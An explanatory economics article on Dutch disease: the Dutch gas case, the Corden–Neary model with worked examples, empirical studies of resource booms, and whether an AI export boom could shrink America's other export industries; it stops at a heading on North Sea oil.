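# Dutch disease and AI: could an AI export boom shrink a country's other export industries?

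## What is Dutch disease, and why is it now said of AI?

Economists call it Dutch disease when a boom in one export industry shrinks a country's other export industries. When a country finds gas, or the world price of its coffee doubles, foreign money pours in. Its people and government spend some of that money on things only local workers can supply, such as construction and restaurant meals, which raises local wages and prices. The currency often rises too. A factory that sells abroad must then pay higher wages but gets no more for its goods, so it may close if its margins were already thin, even as the country as a whole gets richer.

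Economists developed the idea for oil, gas and minerals. By 2026 several were applying it, or a similar idea, to artificial intelligence.

### The gas under Groningen

In 1959, after eleven years of test drilling, a joint venture of Shell and Jersey Standard (now part of ExxonMobil) struck gas under Groningen, a province in the north-east of the Netherlands. The owners kept quiet about the size of the find. The economics minister eventually told parliament that the country's known reserves were at least 350 billion cubic metres. Time's *The Netherlands* described this as enough to supply the whole Common Market for at least eight years. Dutch wells produced about 2 billion cubic metres in the decade to 1962 and 184 billion in the next decade, according to Jorna (2018), in *A Social Cost-Benefit Analysis of Dutch natural gas extraction*.

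The revenue from the gas came later than the gas itself, and most of it went through the state. *De verzoekingen van onze aardgasrijkdom* ("The temptations of our natural gas wealth"; Kremers, 1986) reports that the state's gas revenue rose from 0.2% of national income a year in the late 1960s to 3.2% in the late 1970s and 6.1% in 1982, when gas supplied about a sixth of the state's current income. The guilder, then the Dutch currency, rose strongly against competitors' currencies until 1980. Dutch exporters at first held down their prices abroad and accepted thinner margins. In 1977 they raised prices, and their share of world goods exports fell by about a tenth.

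According to Kremers, industrial output grew by 7% a year from 1963 to 1973 and by 1.1% a year from 1974 to 1978, then shrank slightly. Industrial employment had been falling by 1% a year, but after 1973 it fell by more than 2.5% a year. Labour costs rose from 72.5% of value added in manufacturing in the mid-1960s to 92% by 1979–83, which left very little for profit. In services, where most firms had no foreign competitor, the share barely changed, going from 75% to 74%. Hardly any of the lost factory workers had gone to the gas fields, which needed few people. The pressure on industry came instead through wages, spending and the guilder.

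The Economist named the pattern on 26 November 1977, in an article headed "The Dutch Disease". The magazine recalled its reasoning in 2014, in a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib. Dutch exports had soared, yet unemployment rose from 1.1% to 5.1% between 1970 and 1977 and companies were cutting investment. The magazine mainly blamed the strong guilder, but added that gas created few jobs and that the low interest rates meant to restrain the guilder had driven investment out of the country. Kremers recalls another warning from The Economist that year, that the Dutch were consuming their gas wealth and would wake up in the next century with a monumental hangover. Many people in the Netherlands saw this as part of the disease too. Public spending rose from 44% of GDP in 1970 to 61% in 1983. *Dutch Natural Gas Revenues and Fiscal Policy* (Wierts and Schotten, 2008) links the rise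 to the gas money, but also to the oil crisis and stagnation in Europe.

Econlib doubts that gas caused much of the trouble, since unemployment soared all over Western Europe in the 1970s. Kremers concedes a good deal of this. Until 1978 Dutch industry declined barely faster than Belgian industry, and Dutch unions and employers had tied wages to consumer prices, which would have hurt exporters even without gas. The Dutch did clearly worse than neighbours with no energy of their own only after 1978, so the best evidence for the disease comes from after it was named.

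The timing also raises doubts about how much gas was to blame. Bruegel's *The new Dutch disease* (2012) places a marked rise in the guilder's real value in the 1960s, when Belgium and Germany saw nothing similar. But gas was bringing the state almost no revenue then, and a likelier cause is that Dutch wages were catching up. Dekker and Missemer's *Experiencing the Resource Curse* describes a post-war policy of keeping Dutch wages below those elsewhere in Western Europe to win export markets, which left room for a sharp rise later. Gylfason's *The Dutch Disease* (2006) points out that Dutch exports later climbed from under 40% of GDP to 65%, and that the feared loss of industry never came. The Dutch case shows that exporters were squeezed and that gas contributed, but it is weak evidence that gas alone can ruin a country's industry.

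### The vocabulary

*Tradable* goods and services, such as steel, tulip bulbs and software, compete on a world market, so a Dutch steelmaker cannot charge much more than a German one. *Non-traded* goods and services, such as haircuts and flats, have to come from nearby, so local demand and wages determine their prices.

The industry whose income surges is the *booming sector*. The *lagging sector* is everything else that sells on world markets, usually manufacturing, sometimes farming. The booming sector need not produce a mineral. In *Dutch Disease*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, Ebrahimzadeh (2017) says that any large inflow of foreign currency can start the process, and gives the example of Colombia in the late 1970s. Coffee prices rose after frost destroyed Brazil's crop, and Colombia's coffee boom hurt its manufacturing.

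The *real exchange rate* is a country's price level relative to that of other countries, measured in the same currency. It equals E × P / P*, where P is the price level at home, P* is the price level abroad, and E is the amount of foreign money that one unit of home money buys. If a guilder buys one German mark, and the same basket of goods costs 100 guilders in the Netherlands and 100 marks in Germany, the real exchange rate is 1. It rises to 1.1 if the guilder climbs to 1.10 marks, or if the guilder stays at one mark and Dutch prices rise by 10%. Fixing the exchange rate therefore doesn't protect exporters from such a rise. If the guilder climbs, a Dutch firm that sells a machine in Germany for 1,000 marks receives 909 guilders instead of 1,000, while its wage bill in guilders stays the same.

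In economics, *rent* is profit above what is needed to keep a business running. If a company can produce gas for 2 cents a unit, including a normal return to its investors, and sells it for 10 cents, the other 8 cents are rent. A rich gas field yields rent, and so can a technical lead, until rivals catch up. Rent matters here because it is the part of a boom's income that a country can spend, tax or save without stopping the production that earns it.

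The *terms of trade* are the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports. If the price of gas doubles and the price of cars stays the same, a gas exporter can buy twice as many cars with the same amount of gas, so its terms of trade have improved.

The *current account* is a country's balance with the world on trade and cross-border income. A German firm's subscription to an American AI model adds to the American balance, and a dividend that an American technology company pays to a shareholder in Oslo subtracts from it. The trade part, exports minus imports, must also equal what the country earns minus what it spends. *Will “Drill Baby, Drill” Deindustrialise America?* (Baldwin, 2026) applies this rule to the American oil and gas boom of the 2010s. If a country earns an extra $100 billion from a booming export and spends all of it, its trade balance cannot improve, so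 its other exports must fall or its imports must rise, by $100 billion between them. This accounting explains a good part of Dutch disease without reference to the currency.

### From gas to AI

The most ambitious forecast of what AI might do to American trade comes from Ricardo Hausmann and Andrés Velasco, economists who were ministers in Venezuela, which depends on oil, and Chile, which depends on copper. In *The real question about the world’s AI future* (April 2026), they asked what the world economy would have to look like to justify the share prices of eleven American technology businesses, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. They assume that by 2036 these firms will be worth 20 times their yearly profit, keep 20% of sales as profit, and get 65% of their additional sales from abroad. The firms would then need about $2.4 trillion a year in additional foreign revenue,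 which is roughly the value of all American goods exports today and more than twice the current account deficit.

The order of magnitude is easy to check. A firm worth 20 times its profit, with profit at a fifth of sales, is worth four times its sales. François Meunier, a French economist who took up the argument two weeks later, puts the combined market value of the eleven firms at $24 trillion and their sales at $1.9 trillion. To justify that value, they would have to sell $6 trillion a year, an increase of $4.1 trillion, and 65% of the increase is $2.7 trillion. The calculation shows what sales investors must be counting on, but doesn't predict whether those sales will happen.

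Hausmann and Velasco then ask how the rest of the world would pay. Countries can pay with exports, with investment income, by selling assets or by borrowing, but American tariffs make it harder to pay with exports. Hausmann and Velasco also argue that the world would absorb so much extra American supply only if its relative price fell, which would worsen the United States' terms of trade. They expect a fight over who taxes the rents, since the firms employ fewer than a million people and governments everywhere will want a share.

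The article never uses the phrase "Dutch disease" or makes an argument about the dollar. It compares the new revenue with the current account deficit, but doesn't say outright that the deficit will become a surplus. One of its points also weakens the comparison with gas. If AI gets cheaper as America sells more of it, the windfall will be smaller and will put less pressure on everyone else's costs.

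Meunier (2026), in *IA et tech, un atout décisif pour le commerce extérieur des États-Unis* ("AI and tech, a decisive asset for US foreign trade"), thinks a large American current account surplus is fairly likely, and soon. Foreigners would have to earn the money for it by selling America things other than digital services. The industries that make those things employ far more people than digital services do, so America would lose factory jobs. A surplus would also raise demand for dollars and push the currency up, which would hurt American industry further. He says that Hausmann and Velasco neglected the effect on the dollar because it is uncertain. Meunier does not use the term "Dutch disease" either, but he describes the same pattern, in which one export boom strengthens the currency and shrinks the industrial sector.

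He overstates how much service exports would rise. He assumes that the eleven firms' sales grow by 9% a year and that two-thirds of the growth goes abroad. On those assumptions, exports would rise by about $0.7 trillion after five years and $1.7 trillion after ten. His figures of almost $2 trillion and almost $3 trillion are two-thirds of all the firms' sales in those years, rather than two-thirds of the growth. The deficit is some $0.9 trillion (he gives it as 3% of GDP), so if nothing else changed, the extra exports would fall short of it in five years and more than cover it in ten.

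In Meunier's own story, though, American imports would rise along with exports to the extent that foreigners pay for AI with cars and machinery, and no surplus would appear. A surplus would appear only to the extent that Americans saved the new income, and then their factories would face fewer extra imports. The country can have some of each, but the same dollar of AI income can't both buy imports and add to the surplus.

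Foreign revenue also differs from exports in both articles. An iPhone assembled in Asia and sold in Paris adds to Apple's foreign revenue, but it isn't shipped from the United States. Its full price is therefore not an American export, though the profit may reach the United States as investment income.

Others have used the term "Dutch disease" itself. The Bank of Korea has warned of a "semiconductor Dutch disease", according to The Korea Times' *Chip-driven growth could fuel Dutch disease risks*. The Economist, which coined the term, has applied it to Taiwan. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, and Ignazio Angeloni, an Italian economist and former member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, have made the comparison for the United States.

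### Three different booms

These writers are discussing different kinds of AI activity, which the example of a single AI server can illustrate. A factory in Taiwan makes the server's chips and sells them to an American company, so Taiwan earns export income from *AI hardware*. The company then installs the server in a new building in Virginia. This *investment in data centres at home* employs electricians and uses grid capacity, and for the moment it worsens the American trade balance because the chips are imported. The United States starts exporting *AI services* only when a foreign customer, such as an insurer in Frankfurt, pays a monthly fee to use AI that runs on the server.

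Hardware exports are so far the easiest to see in the trade figures. Goldman Sachs describes an "AI-driven super surplus" in South Korea and Taiwan, according to Financial News' *AI-driven super surplus likely to push South Korea's rates up* (2026). The usual worry is that a boom will cost a country its factories, but the booming sector there is itself manufacturing, so the worry applies only to the factories that do not make chips.

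The United States is building data centres on a very large scale. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies rose from 0.3% of GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, and that forecasters expect about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. Building on that scale can take workers, power and capital away from other industries, and it may attract foreign investment that strengthens the dollar. But a country can spend heavily on data centres without earning anything from abroad.

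Selling AI services to foreigners is the part of the AI boom most like selling gas. Money arrives from abroad, few people work in the industry, and much of the income may be rent. Whether an AI export boom would shrink a country's other export industries is therefore mainly a question about these sales. This is harder to answer from American data because building data centres could strengthen the dollar or cause a shortage of electricians years before AI services earn enough abroad to matter.

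## How does a booming export sector shrink the others?

The standard explanation comes from Corden and Neary's *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (1982). They had Dutch gas, British oil and Australian minerals in mind, but they meant the model to apply equally to technologically advanced industries that displace older ones, as in Ireland, Japan and Switzerland.

### Three sectors, one workforce

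The model country produces energy, manufactured goods and services. Energy is the booming sector, manufacturing is the lagging sector, and services stand for everything that isn't traded internationally. The country is too small to affect world prices, so its producers take the world price for energy and manufactured goods. Only the price of services depends on domestic supply and demand.

In the simplest version, each sector has its own equipment, which the other two can't use. Workers move between the three sectors until the wage is the same everywhere, and wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. The boom begins when energy companies find a way to get more output from the same workers and equipment. In a country that exports energy, a rise in the world price of energy would have much the same effect.

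Corden and Neary define the real exchange rate as the price of non-traded goods relative to the price of tradable goods. In their model, it moves together with the country's price level relative to that of other countries. Tradable goods such as steel cost the same everywhere when priced in one currency, so a country can become more expensive than others only if its non-traded goods, such as haircuts and flats, become more expensive. If non-traded goods make up 60% of what people buy, and their price rises by 10% relative to steel, the country's price level rises by about 6% relative to the rest of the world.

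### How manufacturing loses its workers

An energy worker now produces more, so energy companies want more workers and offer higher wages. Some of the people they hire come from factories and others from restaurants. This shift of workers, called the resource movement effect, reduces manufacturing output even before anyone has spent the new income. Corden and Neary call this loss *direct deindustrialisation*.

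The spending effect begins when shareholders, workers and the government spend some of the new income on cars and some on restaurant meals. Importers can bring in more cars at the world price, but the extra meals have to be made locally. Restaurants raise their prices, can then afford higher wages, and hire people away from factories. Factory owners have to match those wages but can't charge more, because the world market sets the price of their goods. Corden and Neary call the resulting loss of output *indirect deindustrialisation*. The resource movement effect adds to this loss, because restaurant meals become scarcer and more expensive when cooks leave for the gas fields.

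Services can grow or shrink, because higher spending draws workers into them while the energy companies' hiring draws workers out. Manufacturing loses workers either way.

When the booming sector employs few people, the spending effect dominates. Corden and Neary thought this was true of British oil, and the Dutch gas fields hired hardly any of the workers that industry lost. The World Bank paper *Demystifying Dutch Disease* (Kojo 2014) considers the extreme case of an industry that hires nobody locally. Only the spending effect is left, as when a country receives foreign aid or its people receive money from relatives abroad.

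An industry with a small payroll can still take a lot from others, though. Liboreiro (2025), in *Intermediate inputs in Dutch disease. Copper in Chile*, models a second route, through the goods and services that firms buy from other firms and use up in production. A mine may employ few people but need a great deal of electricity, water and transport. These are hard to import, and new supply takes time to build. If mines bid up the price of electricity, a foundry's costs rise even if none of its workers leave. Power companies and hauliers also take on staff to serve the mines, so the boom uses more of the country's labour than the mines employ directly.

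Corden and Neary looked at a related case, in which the world price of energy rises and the country's own factories also use energy. The higher price hurts those factories in the same way as worse technology would, and adds to the fall in manufacturing output.

### An economy of 100

A hypothetical country has a GDP of 100, with 60 from non-traded goods, 30 from manufacturing and 10 from the booming sector. Its exports equal its imports. The booming sector's exports then rise by 5 without additional workers. People spend the whole windfall, 60% on non-traded goods and the rest on tradable ones.

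Demand for non-traded goods rises by 3. These goods have to be produced at home, and the workers can come only from manufacturing, so manufacturing output falls by 3, or 10%. Demand for tradable goods rises by 2. The additional exports of 5 therefore pay for 2 of additional tradable consumption and 3 of imports to replace the lost manufacturing output.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traded output | 60 | 63 |
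| Manufacturing output | 30 | 27 |
| Booming sector's output | 10 | 15 |
| GDP at the old prices | 100 | 105 |
| Tradable goods used at home | 40 | 42 |

The country is 5% richer, but its manufacturing output is a tenth lower than it would have been without the boom. In a country that is growing for other reasons, manufacturing could suffer from Dutch disease and still expand, but more slowly. Kojo warns against using manufacturing's share of GDP as evidence, because a boom in one sector lowers every other sector's share. If manufacturing had stayed at 30 in this example, its share would still have dropped from 30% to 28.6%.

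The arithmetic depends on several simplifying assumptions. The booming sector hires nobody, no one saves any of the windfall, and there are no unemployed workers. A worker who moves from a factory to a restaurant produces the same value as before. People also buy the 3 extra units of non-traded goods no matter how much the price rises, which is the least realistic assumption.

An equation in Corden and Neary's appendix makes it possible to relax that last assumption. In simpler notation, and for small changes, it is:

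p = b × (η × g + φ × x) / (φ × (1 − s) + ε)

Here p is the percentage rise in the price of non-traded goods relative to tradable ones, and b is the percentage by which the booming sector's output rises with unchanged workers and equipment. η × g represents the spending effect, where g is the booming sector's share of national income and η is the percentage by which demand for non-traded goods rises when income rises by 1%. φ × x represents the resource movement effect, where φ is the percentage by which producers of non-traded goods raise output when their price rises by 1% relative to wages. x is the booming sector's share of the economy-wide change in hiring when wages change, and s is the non-traded producers' share of that change. ε is the percentage by which people cut their purchases of non-traded goods when the price rises by 1%.

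In the economy of 100, b is 50%, g is 0.1, and x is zero because the booming sector hires nobody. If η is 1, demand for non-traded goods rises by 5%, which is the 3 units in the example. Suppose φ is 1 and s is two-thirds, to match the relative sizes of the non-traded sector and manufacturing. If people don't react to prices at all (ε = 0), non-traded goods become 15% more expensive relative to tradable ones. Wages rise by s × p, or 10%, relative to the price of factory goods, and manufacturing shrinks by 10%.

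If people do react, and ε is 0.5, the price of local services rises by only 6% and wages by 4%. Manufacturing output then falls by only 1.2 units, or 4%. This is less than half the fall that the same windfall causes when people don't react, because they buy more imported goods instead of bidding up the price of local services.

The equation also helps explain why Corden and Neary could not say whether workers gain. In the 15% case, a worker's pay buys 10% more cars but about 5% fewer haircuts. Someone who spends 60% of their pay on non-traded goods gains about 1%. Someone who spends more than two-thirds of it on them loses, as factory owners do in every case.

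### Through the currency or through prices

Corden and Neary's model has no money in it, so it determines only relative prices. Non-traded goods must become more expensive relative to tradable ones, but how this happens in practice depends on the exchange rate system.

Corden (2012), in *The Dutch Disease in Australia*, described how this happens in a country with a floating currency. Higher export income and foreign financing for new mines both raise demand for the currency. Some money flows out again to pay for imports, dividends to foreign shareholders and purchases of foreign assets, but Corden expected the currency to rise on balance. If the extra spending at home threatens to cause inflation, the central bank raises interest rates, which attracts more foreign money and pushes the currency up further. Kojo notes that under a floating rate, much of the real appreciation comes from the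 rise in the currency rather than from higher domestic prices.

If the government fixes the exchange rate, the central bank has to buy the incoming foreign money at the fixed price with newly issued local money. Unless the bank withdraws that money from circulation, people spend more, and wages and the prices of non-traded goods rise.

In the economy of 100, a factory ends up in much the same position whether the exchange rate is fixed or floating. Suppose non-traded goods have to become 15% dearer relative to tradable ones. Under a fixed rate, the price of tradable goods doesn't change, non-traded goods go up by 15% and wages rise by 10%. Under a floating rate, if the central bank keeps the average consumer price steady, the currency rises enough to reduce the local price of tradable goods by about 9%, while non-traded goods go up by 6% and wages by 1%. Either way, labour becomes about 10%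 dearer relative to the tradable goods the factory sells. Measured in money, profits fall further under the floating rate. But consumer prices rise by 9% under the fixed rate, so the owner's profits lose about the same purchasing power in both cases.

Governments can delay this. In a second paper from 1982, Neary added money to the model and considered a government that holds its currency down to protect manufacturers. According to *Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary*, a critical review of the literature, Neary concluded that this policy would weaken the spending effect and preserve the economy's old structure for a time, but that the real exchange rate would eventually rise anyway.

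### When the other exporters need not shrink

The spending effect depends on people spending the windfall at home. If they put all of it into foreign assets, demand for restaurant meals doesn't change and no one leaves the factories. If they save half this way, manufacturing in the economy of 100 shrinks by 5% instead of 10%. Corden considered this possibility in a 1984 survey, but pointed out that people have little reason to save if they expect the boom to last. Governments can also save the windfall, which a later section on taxing AI profits covers.

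Profits that go to foreign owners have a similar effect. Corden cites an estimate that foreigners owned about four-fifths of Australia's mining operations. If four-fifths of the windfall of 5 left the country as dividends, residents would have only 1 to spend, 0.6 of it on non-traded goods, and manufacturing would shrink by 2%. In practice, somewhat more would stay, because the government taxes the profits first and foreign-owned companies buy supplies and construction locally.

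Unemployment only partly protects other export industries. Corden and Neary considered a country in which people are out of work because real wages can't fall. The booming sector can then hire the unemployed instead of taking workers from factories, so the resource movement effect disappears. The spending effect remains, probably because more expensive services raise the cost of living, so wages have to rise to keep their real value, including in factories. Dutch unions and employers tied wages to consumer prices in this way in the 1970s. In the economy of 100, manufacturing would be unaffected only if unemployed people produced the 3 additional units of non-traded goods and factory wages didn't rise.

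In the model, an energy boom can even expand manufacturing if capital can move between industries, as it can over a longer period. Suppose that a factory uses two machines per worker and a service firm uses one, and that the two sectors together have 100 workers and 140 machines. All the workers and machines are in use only if 40 people work in factories and 60 in services. The energy sector then hires 10 of these workers. The remaining 90 can keep all 140 machines running only if 50 of them work in factories and 40 in services. Manufacturing grows because it uses more machines per worker. Corden and Neary call this "pro-industrialisation".

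A rise in the price of services would weaken this boost to manufacturing but not reverse it. The spending effect still draws workers and machines out of manufacturing, so the total effect depends on which is stronger. When the booming sector hires almost nobody, only the spending effect remains, and manufacturing shrinks. If capital can also move in and out of the energy sector, manufacturing can grow or shrink. It is then certain to shrink only if its capital per worker falls between that of the other two sectors.

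Kojo describes a case where workers and capital both move freely across borders. Restaurants can then meet any extra demand with foreign cooks and foreign capital, so wages, prices and the real exchange rate don't change, and all three sectors expand. No country is quite like this, but immigration and foreign investment can bring a country closer to it. Corden's survey adds that immigrants also need haircuts and housing, so they create some of the demand they help to meet.

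Corden and Neary note that manufacturing as a whole also need not shrink, because parts of it don't compete with foreign producers. Bakeries and ready-mix concrete plants, for example, count as manufacturing in the statistics but sell only nearby, so a boom helps them.

### The Balassa–Samuelson effect

A country's real exchange rate can also rise because all its exporters are doing well. The economists Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson described this in 1964. Suppose factory workers learn to produce 10% more an hour and barbers don't. Factories can then raise wages by 10% without losing profit. Barbershops have to match the raise or lose their staff, so the price of a haircut rises by 10%. According to *Imperfect Mobility of Labor Across Sectors* (Cardi and Restout, 2014), the theory predicts that when productivity in tradable industries rises 1% relative to non-traded ones, the relative price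 of non-traded goods also rises 1%.

An economist couldn't tell the Balassa–Samuelson effect apart from Dutch disease by looking only at the real exchange rate. In both cases, wages rise and haircuts become more expensive. But in the Balassa–Samuelson case, exporters can afford the higher wages because their own workers produce more. In the economy of 100, factory wages rise by as much as 10% even though factory workers are no more productive than before.

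Dutch disease and the Balassa–Samuelson effect overlap, since the boom in Corden and Neary's model is a rise in productivity in one tradable industry. They differ in whether the other export industries also become more productive. Comparing wages with productivity in those industries is therefore a better test than looking at the exchange rate. In the Netherlands, labour costs took up a growing share of manufacturers' value added, which fits Dutch disease better than Balassa–Samuelson, although linking wages to consumer prices could also have raised that share.

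An AI boom could raise other exporters' costs while also making them more productive. Foreign subscriptions to an American AI model would put upward pressure on American carmakers' costs, but if the carmakers used the same model to produce more cars per worker, they could afford higher wages.

### A model without money or capital flows

*Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary* criticises the original model for describing a barter economy with no money, currency market, saving or cross-border investment. People in the model spend everything they earn, so trade always balances. Actual energy exporters usually run large trade surpluses during a boom and put part of the money abroad. A model that leaves this out will overstate the spending effect.

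Corden and Neary listed most of these limits themselves, and other economists soon removed some of them. *Energy and Resource Allocation* (1982), by Michael Bruno and Jeffrey Sachs, allowed for international capital flows and for households and firms that plan ahead. The criticism therefore applies more to the basic model than to the theory of Dutch disease as a whole.

The basic model leaves out money but still explains relative prices fairly well, because a factory's costs rise relative to its prices whether the currency strengthens or wages rise. However, it misses the harm from higher interest rates. When a central bank raises rates to restrain a boom, borrowing becomes more expensive, which hurts manufacturers more than most service firms because manufacturers need a lot of equipment.

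Corden and Neary's model also leaves out capital flows, which is a more serious gap. Foreign investors often move money into a country because they expect a boom to continue, and they can take it out when they change their minds. Botta, an economist at the University of Greenwich, argues that such inflows make the exchange rate unstable during resource booms and that this uncertainty further damages manufacturing. In the model, other exporters suffer only once the booming sector is producing more. But if foreigners buy shares in a country's AI companies years before those companies earn much abroad, the currency can rise and hurt other exporters in the meantime.

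## How strong was the effect in past resource booms?

In the economy of 100, each dollar of windfall reduced manufacturing output by 60 cents, but that figure followed from the assumptions. The effect is harder to measure in real booms, because nobody can observe what a country would have exported if it had never found oil. Estimates range from heavy losses for other exporters to gains for some manufacturers.

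### Other exports lost per dollar

When a country earns another dollar from oil or copper, it can export less of other things, import more, or save the money abroad. Harding and Venables (2015), in *The implications of natural resource exports for non-resource trade*, estimated how much of the dollar goes to each use. They compared each of 41 net exporters of fuel, metals and ores with itself over time, from 1970 to 2006, adjusting for the size of the rest of the economy, demand from trading partners, and events that affected every country in a given year.

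A 1% rise in resource exports went with a 0.34% fall in other exports. Other exports were on average 2.17 times as large as resource exports, so each extra dollar of resource exports went with a loss of 74 cents in other exports. Imports rose by 23 cents, which left about 3 cents to save. The 90% confidence interval for the lost exports is wide, from 41 cents to $1.08. Most of the fall in other exports came within the first year.

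For each extra dollar of resource exports, manufactured exports fell by 46 cents, services by 17 cents and food and farm products by 6 cents. Harding and Venables had expected manufacturing to fall more than farming, because a manufacturer can move production to another country when costs rise, while a farm is tied to its land. Within manufacturing, exports fell most in industries whose goods are cheap to transport.

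The loss also varied a good deal between groups of countries:

| Countries | Other exports lost per dollar of resource exports | Change in imports |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 74 cents | +23 cents |
| 20 most dependent on resources | 32 cents | −4 cents |
| 21 less dependent | 57 cents | +51 cents |
| 23 with higher incomes | 91 cents | +15 cents |
| 18 with lower incomes | 47 cents | +29 cents |

The estimate of 74 cents for all 41 countries may be too high for a typical resource exporter. The more and the less dependent countries both lost less than that. The most dependent countries had the larger percentage response (0.61%, against 0.15%), but they had few other exports to lose. The calculation for all 41 countries multiplies an average response by an average ratio, so it combines the strong response of one group with the large export industries of the other. When Harding and Venables compared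 the countries with one another, using averages for the whole period, the loss was 39 cents.

A fall in exports can also overstate or understate the fall in production. If Norwegians have more money and buy furniture that a local factory used to ship to Germany, exports fall but the factory is no worse off. When imports replace goods that local factories used to sell at home, production can fall without affecting exports.

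### Exchange rates after giant discoveries

Harding and Venables remarked that economists had struggled to find the rise in the real exchange rate that the theory predicts. Giant oil and gas discoveries offer a good test, because an oil company can decide when to drill but not when it will strike a giant field. In *Boom goes the price*, Harding, Stefanski and Toews (2020) found that a discovery worth 10% of a country's GDP raised its real exchange rate by 1.5% within ten years. The rise came from higher prices for non-traded goods, and workers moved from traded to non-traded industries, as in Corden and Neary's model. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated a 14% rise for a discovery worth a year's GDP.

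This is close to what the economy of 100 would suggest. In that example, a windfall of 5% of GDP raised the price of non-traded goods relative to tradable ones by 6% to 15%, which raised the country's price level by about 4% to 9%. If a discovery worth 10% of GDP paid out evenly over ten years, it would bring in 1% of GDP a year, and by the same arithmetic the price level would rise by 0.7% to 1.8%. The comparison is rough because many fields produce for more than ten years. If the income were spread over twenty years, the measured rise would be larger than the model predicts.

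The real exchange rate began to rise before the new oil fields produced anything, which Corden and Neary's model can't explain. Governments and households can borrow against future oil income, and companies spend heavily on developing a field before they sell any oil from it.

### Norway and Australia

Norway's manufacturers seem to have gained from an oil boom. *Boom or gloom?* (Bjørnland and Thorsrud, 2014) studied Norway from 1996 to 2012 and Australia from 1991 to 2012, using about 50 series for each country on output, employment, wages, prices and investment. From the way these series moved together, Bjørnland and Thorsrud estimated the separate influences of world demand, commodity prices, activity in the resource industry, and activity in the rest of the economy. This let them distinguish a boom in volume, as when a company finds a new field or a better way of drilling, from a rise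 in price.

After a volume boom in Norway, output rose in every private industry studied, including manufacturing. Construction and business services grew faster than manufacturing, so the economy tilted towards non-traded industries. The real exchange rate hardly moved. Over one to two years, such booms accounted for about 23% to 30% of the variation in GDP outside oil and gas, and for 43% to 50% of the variation in productivity. These percentages do not measure how much output the booms added.

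Bjørnland and Thorsrud's explanation is that offshore drilling is technically difficult, so companies that built equipment for deep, cold water learned things they could use elsewhere and passed some of that knowledge on to their suppliers and customers. Iron ore, which drove Australia's boom, poses fewer such problems, and its main difficulties are energy and transport. In Australia, volume booms accounted for only 11% to 12% of the variation in non-mining GDP and 5% to 6% of the variation in productivity. Hotels, restaurants and business services shrank, and manufacturing did too, to some extent.

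Price rises that did not come from stronger world demand were less beneficial for both countries. Norway's real exchange rate rose strongly, and output and employment outside oil increased only slightly. In Australia most industries shrank, while construction, real estate and public employment grew, much as the standard theory predicts. A higher price brings in money without adding to anyone's knowledge, so it may have the spending effect without the spillovers. Norway's large public sector and its oil fund, which saves most of the state's petroleum income abroad, may also have reduced the harm there.

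The cross-country figures don't clearly support this contrast between volume and price. Harding and Venables found that other exports fell by 83 cents for each extra dollar of resource exports when the increase came from volume, and by 66 cents when it came from price, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their equations hold the size of the non-resource economy constant. If an oil boom makes all of a country's other industries more productive, as Bjørnland and Thorsrud think happened in Norway, the 74-cent estimate leaves out any exports gained this way.

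The Norwegian result is also limited, because it covers one country for 17 years and follows industries for only three years after a boom begins. Bjørnland and Thorsrud give ranges for their estimates that have a 68% probability of containing the true value, while economists more often use 90% or 95%.

### Oil counties in the United States

Allcott and Keniston (2014), in *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?*, studied far more cases, following 3,075 American counties from 1969 to 2014. They estimated how much recoverable oil and gas each county had in 1960, then tested whether counties with more of it did better when the national oil and gas industry boomed and worse when it slumped. They also had confidential census records of individual factories.

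The estimates are for a boom that multiplies national oil and gas employment by 2.7, about as large as the boom of the 1970s. They compare two counties, one of which has about $9 million (one standard deviation) more oil and gas per square mile. In that county, earnings per worker rose by an additional 1.8%, total employment by an additional 2.8%, and manufacturing employment by an additional 2.9%. Simple Dutch disease theory predicts that manufacturing employment would fall.

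The factory records show why. Employment rose by 4.6% in factories that supplied the oil industry or used its products, and by 4.3% in other factories that sold mainly to nearby customers, such as concrete plants and bakeries. It fell by 3.3% in factories that had no link to oil and made goods that are easy to transport. This last group corresponds to the lagging sector in Corden and Neary's model, and it shrank as the model predicts, but its productivity did not fall. By the late 1990s, the boom and bust of the 1970s and 1980s had no measurable effect on the counties' wages, population or manufacturing employment.

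### Why the estimates differ

A county has no currency of its own. When drillers strike oil in Texas, a factory there may have to pay higher wages, but it has the same exchange rate as a factory in Ohio. The cost increases that Allcott and Keniston found were therefore small. In the boom of 2007–14, earnings were about 2.3% higher in the counties with more oil and gas. Since labour costs are about a quarter of a manufacturer's revenue, this raised costs by only 0.6% of revenue. Allcott and Keniston contrast this with an estimate for whole countries near the peak of the 1979 boom. In that estimate, by the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, a comparable difference in resource exports raised the price level by about 5.5%.

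For the same reason, comparing counties can't show how an oil boom affects the whole country. If American oil strengthens the dollar, exporters in Texas and Ohio suffer alike, and the loss disappears when an economist subtracts one state's results from the other's. The gains in oil counties are therefore compatible with losses for exporters across the United States.

Workers can also move between counties more easily than between countries. Allcott and Keniston found that people moved to the oil counties within a year or two, which held wages down. Some Gulf states hold wages down in a similar way by bringing in large numbers of foreign workers. This helps explain why the most resource-dependent countries lost only 32 cents of other exports per dollar. Their imports did not rise either, so about 72 cents of each dollar went elsewhere, including savings abroad and money that foreign workers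 sent home. Norway and several Gulf states have built large sovereign wealth funds. In the less dependent countries, lost exports and additional imports add up to $1.08 per dollar, which suggests that these countries spent slightly more than they earned.

The effect also depends on how much the booming industry buys locally. If it orders platforms, pumps and engineering from domestic firms, it creates demand for some of the same manufacturers that it threatens by pushing up wages. If it buys its equipment abroad, those manufacturers still face higher costs but don't receive the orders.

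The effect also depends on what other exports a country has to lose. In a literature survey, *Natural Resources*, van der Ploeg (2011) described the hypothesis that resource booms do more harm where institutions are weak. Yet Harding and Venables found that other exports fell by more in well-governed countries. Their estimates imply a loss of 96 cents per dollar for Chile, which scores well on the rule of law, and 39 cents for Ecuador, which scores badly. Both claims can be true, because van der Ploeg was discussing growth as well as trade. A country with good courts and little corruption is more likely to have attracted mobile manufacturers, which are the firms most likely to leave when costs rise.

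### North Sea oil and the pound

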